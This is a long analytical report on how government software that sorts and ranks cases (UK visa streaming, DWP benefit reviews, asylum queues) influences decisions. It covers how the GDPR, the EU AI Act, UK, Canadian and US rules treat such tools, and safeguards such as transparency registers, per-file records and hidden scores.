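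Visa decisions are also harder to check than benefit payments. A second official can confirm a payment error from the records, but a visa refusal often rests on a prediction that the visitor wouldn't leave, which can't be tested if the applicant never travels. The Home Office could have tested for a feedback loop by having some officials decide applications without seeing the colour ratings. If those officials refused red-rated applicants less often than officials who saw the ratings, the ratings were affecting refusals.

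The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020 in response to the legal challenge, before anyone had published a test of this kind. It told BBC News only that it had been reviewing the tool and would redesign its processes to make them "even more streamlined and secure".

#### What replaced it

The first replacement didn't use nationality. Staff checked each application for four things:

- recent travel to the UK or Ireland, or residence in certain European countries, within the past five years
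- a trip that would cost no more than 10% of the applicant's stated annual income
- two years of work by the applicant or a sponsor
- a planned stay of less than a month

An application that met at least three of these was labelled "non-complex" and went to a junior official. The rest were labelled "complex" and went to a more senior one. The Home Office was now labelling applications by difficulty instead of risk, which should give officials less reason to expect deceit.

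The new criteria could still divide applicants partly by country. Someone planning a £2,000 visit would need an income of at least £20,000 to pass the second test, an income far more common in some countries than in others. In October 2021, after withdrawing the Streaming Tool, the Home Office also brought back a list of nationalities that could face more rigorous examination, again with a minister's authorisation.

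Neal's inspectors found that the system they saw in the winter of 2022–23 appeared to comply with equality law and to identify complex applications accurately. In the 100 cases they examined, officials were generally deciding applications on their merits. Complex applications took longer, however, and the Home Office did too little routine monitoring to know how well the routing worked. Neal recommended regular reviews of the risk profiles, since a profile that isn't updated can perpetuate old suspicions and miss new threats.

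### AI readers who see what others chose

Selection can also reinforce itself when readers see which documents earlier readers picked. Chupilkin (2026) tested this in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* by asking AI agents to choose economics papers to read in full. Each agent was a run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with no memory of earlier runs. It saw, in random order, the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular articles the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, and could choose as many as it liked.

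Chupilkin ran ten groups of 100 agents, one agent after another. In five groups, each agent saw how many earlier agents in its group had chosen each paper. The other five groups saw no counts.

| | Without counts | With counts |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of papers each agent chose | 17.29 | 14.32 |
| Papers with at least one reader, average per group | 74.8 | 53.4 |
| Papers with at least one reader across all five groups | 90 | 73 |
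| Gini coefficient | 0.753 | 0.844 |

The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly the agents' choices were spread across the papers. It is 0 if every paper gets the same number of choices and close to 1 if one paper out of many gets them all. Agents who saw the counts chose 17.2% fewer papers, which might by itself leave more papers without a reader. But when Chupilkin randomly removed choices until every group had the same total, the difference in concentration remained.

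The counts mostly strengthened preferences that the agents already had, since both sets of groups ranked the papers in nearly the same order. Early luck also mattered. In a second experiment, with twenty groups of ten agents, Chupilkin gave randomly chosen papers a head start of five selections. Later agents chose these papers 60% of the time and the others 14.45% of the time. Because the head start was unrelated to a paper's quality, this is strong evidence that the count itself attracted readers.

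The experiment used one model and one set of instructions, and the agents could choose a paper without ever having to read it. The results don't show how officials would behave, or how AI agents would treat case files. Still, an office that uses several AI readers to decide which files deserve a closer look could easily create the same conditions by showing each reader what the others had picked. The office could avoid this by hiding earlier choices until every reader has made its own.

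The count of errors found in benefit reviews contains some information about the claims, even if uneven checking distorts it, whereas the head start in Chupilkin's second experiment contained none. A tool that learns from confirmed errors is therefore safer than one that learns from earlier flags.

### Does targeting find more errors?

Offices defend targeted selection by arguing that it finds more errors per review than random selection. If that is true, it also spares some people with correct claims from review. Suppose 10% of all claims contain an error, but 21% of the claims an office targets do. Reviewing 1,000 targeted claims would find 210 errors and trouble 790 people whose claims were correct. Finding 210 errors by random selection would take about 2,100 reviews and trouble about 1,890 such people.

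The advantage of targeting depends on the error rate among all claims. If that rate were 20%, random selection would find 210 errors in about 1,050 reviews, and the 21% found by targeting would be almost no improvement. If the rate were much lower, 21% would be an impressive result. To find out, DWP would need to review a random group of claims as thoroughly as the selected ones, and the reviewers shouldn't know how each claim was chosen.

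DWP could test the new model against its current method by choosing at random which of the two selects each batch of claims. It should count the money involved as well as the number of errors, because a model could raise the success rate by finding many trivial mistakes. It should also count underpayments, since a model built to find only overpayments would save money but miss claimants who are getting less than they should.

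None of this would show whether the selection was fair. Suppose a tool selects claims from two groups of 1,000, and group A actually has more errors.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 200 | 100 |
| Claims reviewed | 400 | 200 |
| Errors found | 100 | 50 |
| Reviews that find an error | 25% | 25% |
| Correct claims reviewed | 300 of 800 (38%) | 150 of 900 (17%) |

Reviews are equally productive in both groups, and the tool finds half of each group's errors. But a person with a correct claim is more than twice as likely to face a review in group A as in group B. An official who cares most about recovering money may accept this difference, while someone who cares most about people with correct claims may not. More data can show how large the difference is, but someone still has to decide how much is acceptable.

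To know whether its own figures look like this, DWP would have to publish, separately for older, disabled and non-UK claimants, how many the model selects, how often those reviews find an error, and how often random reviews of similar claims find one. The last figure requires enough random reviews in every group, which is expensive for small groups. Without it, a group's high selection rate could reflect either a real difference in errors or past reviews that looked harder at the same people.

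## When the law treats sorting as part of the decision

An asylum applicant can usually ask for reasons and appeal when an official refuses her claim, but she may have nothing to appeal against when software puts her file at position 4,000 in a queue. Legislators and courts have differed on where preparing a decision ends and making one begins, so using the same tool can create heavy legal duties in one country and none in another.

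Suppose an asylum office has 6,000 undecided claims and uses software to rank them. A caseworker takes the top file, reads it, interviews the applicant, and grants or refuses asylum. The software could order the files by date of arrival, by signs that the applicant is ill or in danger, or by a prediction that the claim will fail. The caseworker's formal task is the same under all three rankings, but the law may treat them differently.

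### A credit score that counted as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The word "solely" seems to exempt any tool whose output goes to a person who makes the final decision.

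The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), limited this exemption in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scoring. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that supplies credit scores. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and wanted some of it erased. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions.

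Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's process was automated. On the effects, the German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The judges concluded that if a score plays "a determining role" in lending, producing it is a decision under Article 22, even though the bank makes the final decision on the loan.

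The court's main reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. The ruling still allows credit scoring with the person's explicit consent, when it is necessary for a contract, or under a national law that authorises the scoring and protects the people scored.

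As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores rather than measuring the scores' influence themselves. In another case, a claimant would first have to persuade a national court that officials or companies rely on a score as heavily as those lenders did.

### A ranking inside one office

SCHUFA and the banks were separate organisations, whereas the asylum office both runs the ranking and decides the claims. Part of the court's reasoning therefore doesn't carry over, because the office has the information that the bank lacked. But the special rules for automated decisions require the office to explain the tool's logic only if Article 22 applies, and the office will say it doesn't because a caseworker decides. The applicant could then learn as little as the woman who was dealing with two companies. The court's broad reading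 of "decision" doesn't depend on how many organisations are involved, but the court left open whether it covers a ranking that one office makes for its own staff.

An applicant could try to show that the ranking largely determines whether caseworkers grant asylum. This argument is the closest to SCHUFA, and it could work against a ranking by predicted failure if caseworkers see the prediction or know what a low position means. It wouldn't work against a ranking by date, because a claim's position in that ranking doesn't indicate how strong the claim is.

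She could instead argue that her place in the queue is itself a decision. No person reviews the order, so the processing is fully automated. She wouldn't have to prove that the ranking affected the grant or refusal, but she would have to prove that it caused a delay that affects her significantly. If the office decides 500 claims a month, moving from position 200 to position 260 adds a few days, which is probably too little. Moving from position 500 to position 5,500 adds ten months. The office would reply that somebody has to wait and that the backlog caused the delay. That reply is stronger for a ranking by date than for one that evaluates each applicant.

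The German court's finding about "almost all cases" also shows why influence is hard to prove from outcomes alone. Suppose caseworkers in one office refuse 96 of 100 claims that the software predicts will fail, and colleagues who judge the same claims without seeing the prediction refuse 94. The refusal rate resembles the banks', but the prediction has added only two refusals. In another office, seeing the prediction raises refusals from 40 to 60 out of 100. Caseworkers there appear independent because they still go against the prediction in 40 cases, yet it has added 20 refusals. A court that looked only at how often officials agree with the tool could conclude that it influenced decisions in the first office but not in the second.

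### Preparatory tasks under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the purpose their provider intends. Its list of high-risk purposes includes helping authorities examine asylum applications (*Recital 60*). The provider of a high-risk system must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk and human oversight.

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed purpose if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", in the wording that Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) reproduces. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

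- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

Systems that profile people never qualify for the exemption. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate things such as a person's health, reliability or behaviour. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, as the law firm Freshfields notes, although national authorities supervise them.

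The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives human review a much smaller role than Article 22 does. A provider can't make a system low-risk just by requiring a person to check its output. The Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems. For classification, the person's involvement matters only as evidence that the software's own task is procedural or preparatory.

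#### Which asylum rankings qualify

The European Commission has published examples for migration and asylum. A tool may use the exemption if it sorts or assigns visa files by public and objective criteria, without assessing their content or determining which procedure an applicant goes through. A tool that files documents under fixed labels such as "medical records" may also use it, as long as it doesn't rank them by importance or leave any out. But a tool that scores or flags named travellers and sends them for further checks materially influences the assessment and can't use the exemption.

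A ranking by date should therefore qualify, if it involves AI at all, but a ranking by predicted failure almost certainly wouldn't, because it evaluates each claim and profiles the person who made it.

A system that ranks asylum applicants by illness or danger is harder to classify. It profiles applicants' health, so it can't use the exemption. But the listed purpose is helping to examine whether people are eligible for asylum, and the provider could argue that choosing whom to see first has nothing to do with eligibility. On that view, the system isn't on the list and needs no exemption. The list expressly includes setting priorities for emergency services, which gives the provider some support, since legislators could have named asylum queues too. An applicant could respond that the order may affect how soon somebody collects evidence or interviews a witness.

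A provider can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI module calculates how often people on certain routes overstay, and an ordinary rules engine uses those rates to flag named travellers. The combination is high-risk even though neither part is on its own. A tool made entirely of hand-written rules may still fall outside the Act, because it isn't legally an AI system. The Home Office says IPIC, its immigration case tool, uses no machine learning, so the Act might not cover it even if an EU country adopted it. Article 22 of the GDPR isn't limited to AI systems.

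#### Dates and drafts

The rules for high-risk purposes such as asylum were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). One reason was that technical standards were late. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged.

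Systems already in use before the new date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly. According to the European Commission, systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An asylum office that introduces a ranking tool in 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could run it for about three years before having to comply.

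The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, the consultation closed on 23 July and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines won't be binding, and only the CJEU can settle what the exemption means.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

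The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with new provisions. Under these, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

The consequences of failing the test have also changed. An organisation may now generally take significant decisions by software alone, as long as it tells people about the decisions and lets them respond, ask for a human to step in, and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including data on health, religion and political opinions. These limits matter for asylum claims, which often rest on such data.

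A caseworker who reads the whole file and interviews the applicant is meaningfully involved in the grant or refusal, but one who spends a minute approving each predicted refusal may not be. Neither fact helps an applicant who objects to her place in the queue. She would have to argue, as under the EU rules, that the ranking is itself a significant decision and that no one was meaningfully involved in it.

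#### The complaint about IPIC

On 18 August 2025 Privacy International asked the UK's Information Commissioner to stop the Home Office from using IPIC and the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which helps decide how long people on immigration bail must wear a GPS ankle tag. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* argues mainly from the old Article 22 and adds that both tools would also fail the new rules.

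The group draws its standard for human review from guidance by European data protection regulators. A reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data. The group also relies on a 2023 ruling by an Amsterdam appeal court about Uber, which had removed drivers after its software detected possible fraud. Uber's staff looked into the alerts, but the court called the review little more than a "symbolic act". The reviewers hadn't examined all the relevant information, the drivers had no chance to respond, and Uber hadn't shown that its staff had the right knowledge or training.

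The claim about ankle tags is the stronger of the two. The tool gives each person a "harm score", which sets a minimum period on an ankle tag before the person can move to a handheld tracker. According to Privacy International, caseworkers can't shorten the period on the grounds that the score is too high. If so, the score determines part of the result, much as a low SCHUFA score did. The group also reports that officials ended monitoring altogether in only 0.9% of reviews over three months in 2023. That figure is weaker evidence, because most of the people reviewed may have met the criteria for monitoring. But the group says the tool never recommends ending it.

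IPIC is a harder target because caseworkers can reject its recommendations and have instructions to check other records first. Privacy International objects that:

- the training materials don't explain which records to examine, or how to weigh a person's vulnerabilities against the time that removal will take
- the people affected can't respond to a recommendation
- quality checks are missing for some versions and cover only selected cases in others
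- the screens nudge staff towards acceptance

It also cites the Home Office's own evaluation, which found that staff accepted more recommendations than under earlier systems. This could mean weaker scrutiny or better recommendations. The two sides disagree mainly about the quality of the human review and less about the effects, since Privacy International says the department accepts in its data protection assessment that IPIC's profiling could lead to outcomes with legal effects.

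Privacy International asks the Commissioner to follow SCHUFA, which doesn't bind UK regulators. It argues that organisations could otherwise avoid the law by adding a superficial check at the end. It also points out that IPIC recommends particular enforcement actions as well as doing triage. A tool that only ranked asylum files would be harder to challenge in this way, since the caseworker would have no recommendation to rubber-stamp.

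Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the Commissioner was investigating the claims. The Commissioner does not appear to have ruled on them, and Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* mentioned no ruling at the end of May 2026. An earlier complaint by the group about GPS tagging did lead to a formal warning, after the Commissioner found that the Home Office had failed to assess how intrusive constant tracking was.

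### Tools that assist officials in Canada

Canada's federal government has the widest of these tests. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers technology that assists an official's judgement as well as technology that replaces it. The directive applies however often the official agrees with the tool and however carefully she reads the file, so a department is still bound by it if border officers treat a flag only as advice.

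A ranking of asylum claims by how likely they are to fail would therefore be covered if it feeds into the decision on each claim, and a ranking by illness or danger probably would be too. It is doubtful whether a ranking by date would be covered, because putting claims in date order hardly assists anyone's judgement.

The directive's scope is broad, but the duties it imposes depend on the stakes. A department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two, where the requirements for review and explanation are also stricter.

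The department completes the questionnaire itself, so it has some room to understate a tool's effects. The directive is also an administrative policy, not an act of parliament. An applicant who learned that a department had ignored it would normally need an ordinary legal ground, such as unfair procedure, to challenge the decision in court.

### A principal basis in the United States

American federal agencies follow M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It classes an AI system as "high-impact" if the system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A system can still be high-impact when a human oversees it. Agencies must test high-impact systems, assess their impact, monitor their results and train the people who use them.

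This standard lies between the Canadian and British ones. It doesn't cover a tool that merely assists, but the software doesn't have to decide alone. Because the wording is "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", it can also cover a decision that rests on both a score and an interview.

The ranking could be high-impact if the asylum caseworker sees a prediction that a claim will fail and gives it real weight. If she decides on the file and the interview alone, the ranking isn't a principal basis for her refusal. It may still be a principal basis for the action of leaving some people until last, if the agency accepts that the delay is significant. The agency makes that judgement itself, and an applicant probably couldn't enforce the memorandum in court.

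#### The duty to answer comments

American law on public comments differs in that it requires agencies to answer significant comments whatever role the software plays. The Supreme Court restated this duty in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* in 2015. Roughly, a comment is significant if it raises a point that, if correct, would give the agency a reason to change the rule or would undermine its reasoning. A court can strike down a rule if the agency failed to answer such a point.

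In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court blocked an air pollution plan while a legal challenge to it continued. The majority thought the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to answer a concern about whether the plan still made sense if some states dropped out. The four dissenting justices doubted that commenters had raised the point clearly. An objection can therefore matter in court even when it takes some effort to find among the comments.

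If an American agency had proposed the bus pass scheme in the earlier example, the 30 people who pointed out the legal defect would have had a strong position. They would only have had to show that they had made the point, that it was significant, and that the agency hadn't answered it. They wouldn't have needed to prove that clustering software had filed their point under "concerns about process", or that an official had relied on its list of themes. But the duty applies only to rules, so it wouldn't help anyone challenge the order of asylum files.

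### What a claimant would have to prove

An applicant who thinks a ranking has harmed her would need different evidence under each test.

| Test | What she would have to show | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after SCHUFA | The score had a determining role, or her place in the queue significantly affected her | Outcomes and waiting times by score |
| EU AI Act | The provider intended a listed use, and the exemption doesn't apply | Manuals, sales material and technical documents |
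| UK Act of 2025 | Nobody was meaningfully involved in a significant decision | Time per case, rejection rates, and what reviewers may change |
| Canadian directive | The tool assisted the official's judgement on her case | A description of where the tool comes in the process |
| US memorandum | The output was a principal basis for a decision or action | Instructions to staff, and decisions with and without the score |

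The UK test, like the wording of Article 22, focuses on the final step, so an office can do well under it by improving the caseworker's review without changing the ranking. SCHUFA and the American memorandum put more weight on how much the tool actually influences the decision. The AI Act's test is based mainly on the system's intended purpose, which the provider has to settle before anyone uses the system. The Canadian test requires the least proof, because the tool only has to play a part in the process.

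Under the tests of actual influence, the asylum office holds nearly all the evidence, because few people outside it would know how its caseworkers use a list. Once Article 22 applies, a person has a right to meaningful information about the logic involved, and Privacy International cites a later CJEU case to show how broad that right is. But an asylum applicant may need that information to prove that the ranking had a determining role and that Article 22 therefore applies. The woman in SCHUFA did not have this problem because the German court already accepted that banks rely on the scores.

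### How wide the test should be

The main argument for a narrow test is that a broad one would burden offices with legal duties for tools that mostly do little harm. Almost every office uses software to search, sort or route documents. If anything that affects the order of work counted as a decision, DWP might need a legal basis, an explanation and an appeal route for each letter that its software sends to the pensions team. The European Commission similarly defends the AI Act's closed list of high-risk uses as a way to avoid unnecessary burdens on most AI systems in the areas concerned. Heavy duties could also lead offices to return to informal sorting, which leaves fewer records, or to use hand-written rules that fall outside the AI Act but can be just as unfair.

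A narrow test is also easier to apply in advance. A company that sells a ranking tool can describe its purpose, but it can't know whether caseworkers in an office will follow the ranking without question or ignore it. If the company's duties depended on how caseworkers behaved, a harmless tool could become high-risk because an office lost half its staff and the remaining caseworkers started relying on the ranking.

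The argument for a wide test is that a narrow one is easy to avoid. An office can have software do most of the evaluating, have a person take the final step, and describe everything before it as preparation. The CJEU worried about this in SCHUFA, and the Commission's rule on split systems addresses the same problem. A test that covers only the final step also misses people whose files never get that far, and a court has less to examine when a ranking is more effective at keeping files from the caseworker.

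The Canadian approach answers much of the objection about cost, because the rules can cover a tool without imposing the heaviest duties. A mail router might need only a short assessment and an occasional check. Some cost remains because someone has to assess even the harmless tools. A department that assesses its own tools may also classify too many as harmless.

The Commission's asylum examples suggest that it would be workable to reserve the lightest treatment for tools that sort by public, objective criteria and don't evaluate anyone. A queue in order of arrival meets that standard. IPIC would have trouble meeting it, even though people wrote its rules by hand, because some of those rules are secret and the tool recommends what should happen to a person next. A ranking by illness or danger wouldn't meet it either, although it may be the most humane of the three asylum rankings. An applicant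 whose illness the software failed to recognise would have good reason to want the rules to cover that ranking.

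## Safeguards that make the influence visible and open to challenge

An applicant whose illness the software missed can't object to her place in the queue unless she knows software put her there. A lawyer acting for her would also need to know which tool the office uses, how it treated her file and what the caseworker saw. Governments already publish some of this information, and researchers have suggested ways to provide more. Other safeguards change how reviewers work or how the software presents its results.

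### Public registers

A register lets people outside an office see that a tool exists, what it does and who is responsible for it. In Britain, public bodies fill in a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, and the government publishes the records online. The template dates from 2021 and became mandatory for central government in 2024. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in government, 2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous 12 months. The OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI* later put the total at 125. It also reported that departments had met a commitment to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every relevant tool they had identified by March of that year.

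A tool belongs in the register if it interacts directly with the public or has a "significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect", as DWP explained in a case before the ICO. An office that considers its ranking tool mere assistance could decide that it has no such influence and leave it out. The dispute over whether sorting counts as deciding therefore affects which tools the public learns about. DWP did publish a record of its whitemail tools, while maintaining that they have no influence on benefit decisions.

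Departments compile their own lists of tools, and there is no independent count to check them against. In *AI as Infrastructure*, a commentary published on a sociology teaching site, Thompson concludes that nobody can tell whether the number of records is small. He also complains that departments describe a tool only once it is running and staff depend on it. Consult, the government's tool for finding themes in consultation responses, is an exception, because DSIT published its record while it was still in development.

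#### Consult's entry

Consult's record gives outsiders enough information to question DSIT's conclusions. It describes a test in which two policy advisers each assigned themes to 200 responses for each of three questions, and a senior adviser then decided the correct themes. Consult matched the senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, while the two advisers matched them 70% to 73% of the time. DSIT nevertheless says the software performed about as well as one of the two advisers. It adds that 62% understates the software's performance because partly correct answers got no credit, but the same rule would have lowered the advisers' scores too.

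The record is less useful to someone who wants to object. Under appeals, DSIT wrote, "No decisions are made by the tool, so no appeals process exists." Civil servants can edit the results. Members of the public have to complain to the department that ran the consultation, and each department handles complaints differently. The only training users must do is read a statement about how the tool works. Someone who told a ministry that its bus pass plan was unlawful could learn from the record how Consult assigns themes, but not which themes it assigned to her response.

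#### What registers leave out

The British template at least includes questions about human review, training and appeals. In Canada's register, Das and colleagues found that departments described what their systems could do and how much time they would save, but rarely how staff learn to interpret the results or when they may disregard them. Some departments acknowledged uncertainty by calling a system a pilot. Others emphasised their systems' reliability, and many didn't mention errors. The entry for a tool that verifies identity documents relies on the vague phrase "when certain criteria are met".

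Chinook, software that Canada's immigration department uses to process visa and permit applications, doesn't appear in the register under that name. Das and colleagues can't tell whether the department left it out or listed it under another name. They also cite research that found published official assessments for only 4% of 303 automated government tools in Canada.

Asking agencies to disclose information doesn't guarantee useful answers. For the whitemail tools, DWP entered "N/A" under training and reported that "no key risk was identified" at any stage. In *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the December 2025 record of its fraud model for benefit advances, DWP withheld 17 fields, including how often it uses the model and what data it was developed on. Australian federal agencies have had to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025, but ADM+S's *Government AI transparency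 statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many are hard to find or uninformative.

Registers require little beyond staff time to write and update the entries, and they have clearly helped researchers, since Das and colleagues' study would have been impossible without one. It is less clear whether they improve public trust. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* says the service examined this question for the British records in March 2026, but doesn't give the findings.

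### Can people use disclosed rules to evade them?

Institutions often justify secrecy by arguing that people who knew the rules would evade them. In October 2023 someone asked the Home Office for the impact assessment and training materials for IPIC, its immigration case tool. The department released some of the material, and more after the requester complained to the Information Commissioner. In November 2024 the Commissioner allowed it to withhold the rest. According to the Commissioner's notice, the Home Office had to show only that disclosure "would be likely" to harm immigration controls and that the public interest in secrecy outweighed the public interest in disclosure.

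The Home Office argued that people could learn how to keep their cases from becoming a priority, for example by finding out what caseworkers regard as a barrier to action. The requester replied that knowing a tool's recommendations doesn't reveal how to avoid them, because migrants would also need to know how much weight each factor carries and be able to change the factors that count against them. The Commissioner sided with the Home Office after reading the withheld material and examples that he couldn't repeat in public.

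Both arguments have some force because people can change some facts about their cases and not others. For example, the made-up rule selects files with an expired visa and no open appeal, and puts the oldest first. Someone who knew the rule could lodge a hopeless appeal to avoid selection but couldn't change the age of the file, so publishing the oldest-first ordering would carry little risk.

#### When publication would help

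In the example of the 10,000 letters, publishing the phrases that the classifier looks for could help the 40 people whose urgent letters fell below the cut-off. If they all add the phrases, their letters will compete for a place in the top 1,000. But some people with nothing urgent to report will copy the phrases too. Let x be the number of letters from these people that move up from below the cut-off. If the software can't tell the reworded letters from the original top 1,000, the number of urgent letters that staff reach is on average

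200 × 1,000 / (1,040 + x)

| Non-urgent writers below the cut-off who copy the phrases | Urgent letters that staff reach |
|---|---|
| The office keeps the phrases secret | 160 |
| 1% (90 people) | 177 |
| 2.3% (210 people) | 160 |
| 10% (896 people) | 103 |

Publishing the phrases helps as long as no more than about one in 43 of these people copies them. The calculation favors publication because it assumes that everyone with an urgent problem learns the phrases. An office could test whether publication helps by publishing the phrases in one region first.

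Publishing the rules is riskier for a fraud tool than for other tools, because fraudsters could use them to avoid detection. Some other information about the tool is much less useful to them. According to Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, DWP once refused to give details of its fairness tests in case they "allow fraudsters to understand how the model operates". In July 2025, DWP published an assessment with results by age and nationality. An office can publish error rates and retired rules while keeping its current risk factors confidential.

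#### The cost of having to ask

Secrecy can also harm the institution. The campaign group Foxglove suspected that a DWP fraud algorithm unfairly targeted disabled people, and spent three years finding out how it worked. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that caseworkers receive a randomised mix of high- and low-scoring cases and never see the scores. Foxglove ended the case because it couldn't show that the algorithm made decisions about claims. DWP could have avoided much of the dispute by publishing these details about how cases reach caseworkers at the start.

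Relying on requests also favours persistent people. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, a University of Edinburgh study of requests to DWP, found that people who accept a refusal don't see the same information as those who complain to the Commissioner. In the IPIC notice, the Commissioner noted that anyone can ask an organisation for the data it holds about them, but people won't think to ask unless they suspect that a tool has sorted their case.

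### Records on the file

A register describes a tool in general, so it can't explain why one letter waited. For that, the office needs to record what the software did with the letter and what the reviewer saw. An entry for one of the 10,000 letters might contain:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Position | 4,212 of 10,000, at 9 a.m. on 3 March |
| Score and reason | 0.7%; the software found none of the listed phrases |
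| Tool | Version 3.1, with the phrase list of 12 January |
| Shown to the reviewer | The letter and its place in the list |
| Not shown to the reviewer | The score and the reason for it |
| First opened | 9 March |

With this record, the writer could show that her letter waited six days because she wrote "chucked out" instead of "eviction". The office could then search for other letters with the same wording. It could also use the records to study whether reviewers treat cases differently when they see the score.

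The evidence for such records is thin. Najera and colleagues came close to testing the idea when they had four language models label 40 public comments. They kept each label with the model's name and a quotation from the comment, so that a later reader could see how each model had reached its interpretation. They didn't test whether the records helped anyone contest a label.

Records can fail as a safeguard when they don't identify the version of the tool. DSIT's entry for Consult names GPT-4o, but under "model version" it gives the version of the programming interface the department uses to access the model. DWP put "N/A" in that field for the whitemail tools and withheld the answer for the fraud model. The departments may keep better records internally, but an outsider couldn't use these entries to repeat a result.

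The recorded reason can also mislead. A classifier that adds up the weights of words can list exactly which words raised or lowered a score, but a language model's written reason may sound plausible without reflecting how the model reached its result. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, in one case even though the explanations were unrelated to how the algorithm worked. An office could keep the reason for later checks without showing it to the reviewer before she decides.

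Storing more information about people puts their privacy at greater risk. DWP deletes the data it uses to classify whitemail and passes on only the result. Staff can still call up the scanned letter, so the department could repeat the classification later if it kept the exact version of the tool.

### Changes to the reviewer's task

An office can also reduce the influence of a tool by changing what reviewers see and what it asks them to do.

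#### Random cases and hidden scores

DWP's fraud model for benefit advances is a rare working example of such safeguards. It sends high-risk applications to staff, mixed with others from a randomly selected control group. According to DWP, staff don't see a risk score and don't know that a model made the referral.

Hiding the score should prevent reviewers from anchoring on it, and the random cases provide a baseline for judging the model. DWP says the model was about three times as good as random selection at identifying fraud risk in 2024–25. That comparison would be much less convincing if reviewers had known which applications the model had rated as risky. The comparison still relies on their judgement, because DWP counts a referral as correct if they refuse the payment.

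The method works less well if most of the referrals are high-risk, and DWP doesn't publish the proportions. Suppose 15% of high-risk applications and 5% of random ones are fraudulent. If nine in ten referrals are high-risk, 14% of all referrals are fraudulent, and staff may learn to be suspicious of every referral. If half are high-risk and half are random, the share falls to 10%, but more innocent applicants are checked.

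DWP reports that the median payment arrives one day later when staff approve a high-risk application than when an application is approved automatically. Even a day can matter to these applicants, who asked for money because they can't wait for their first benefit payment. An office that adds random cases to those its staff review has to decide how many applicants to delay in order to learn whether its model works.

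In a queue for help, the random cases could come from below the cut-off, as in a continuous elusion test. The people who wrote those letters would benefit, since staff would read them sooner.

#### Reading before seeing the score

An office that wants reviewers to use the score can have them record a preliminary judgement first. Green cites experiments in which this kind of step improved how people worked with algorithms, and calls it a promising direction for more research.

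Recording a preliminary judgement before seeing the score also shows how the score affects decisions. Suppose a caseworker reads 200 files, records her view of each, and changes her mind about 30 of them after seeing the score. A colleague who hasn't seen the score can reread those 30 files to check whether the changes were improvements. Without the preliminary judgements, the office wouldn't know which files the score had affected.

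This safeguard requires the reviewer to read every file before using the tool, so it doesn't help an office that bought the tool to avoid that reading. She may also rush her first answer because she knows she can change it. The ranking still affects her before she forms an opinion, because it determines which files she receives. An office can reduce position bias by shuffling each day's files after the software has selected them, but the reviewer still won't see the files below the cut-off.

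#### Equal effort to accept and reject

If a form makes rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it, as critics say of IPIC, an office can ask staff for a reason either way. If staff accept 800 of 1,000 recommendations and spend 30 seconds explaining each acceptance, this adds almost seven hours of work. Asking for reasons on a random tenth of acceptances would take only 40 minutes. If the question appeared only after staff clicked to accept, they wouldn't know beforehand which acceptances they would have to explain.

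But staff may paste the same sentence into every box. The evidence that equal effort would change decisions is also indirect. It comes mainly from Allegheny County, where staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop high-risk reports. Green lists written reasons and supervisor approval among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate.

### The case against relying on human review

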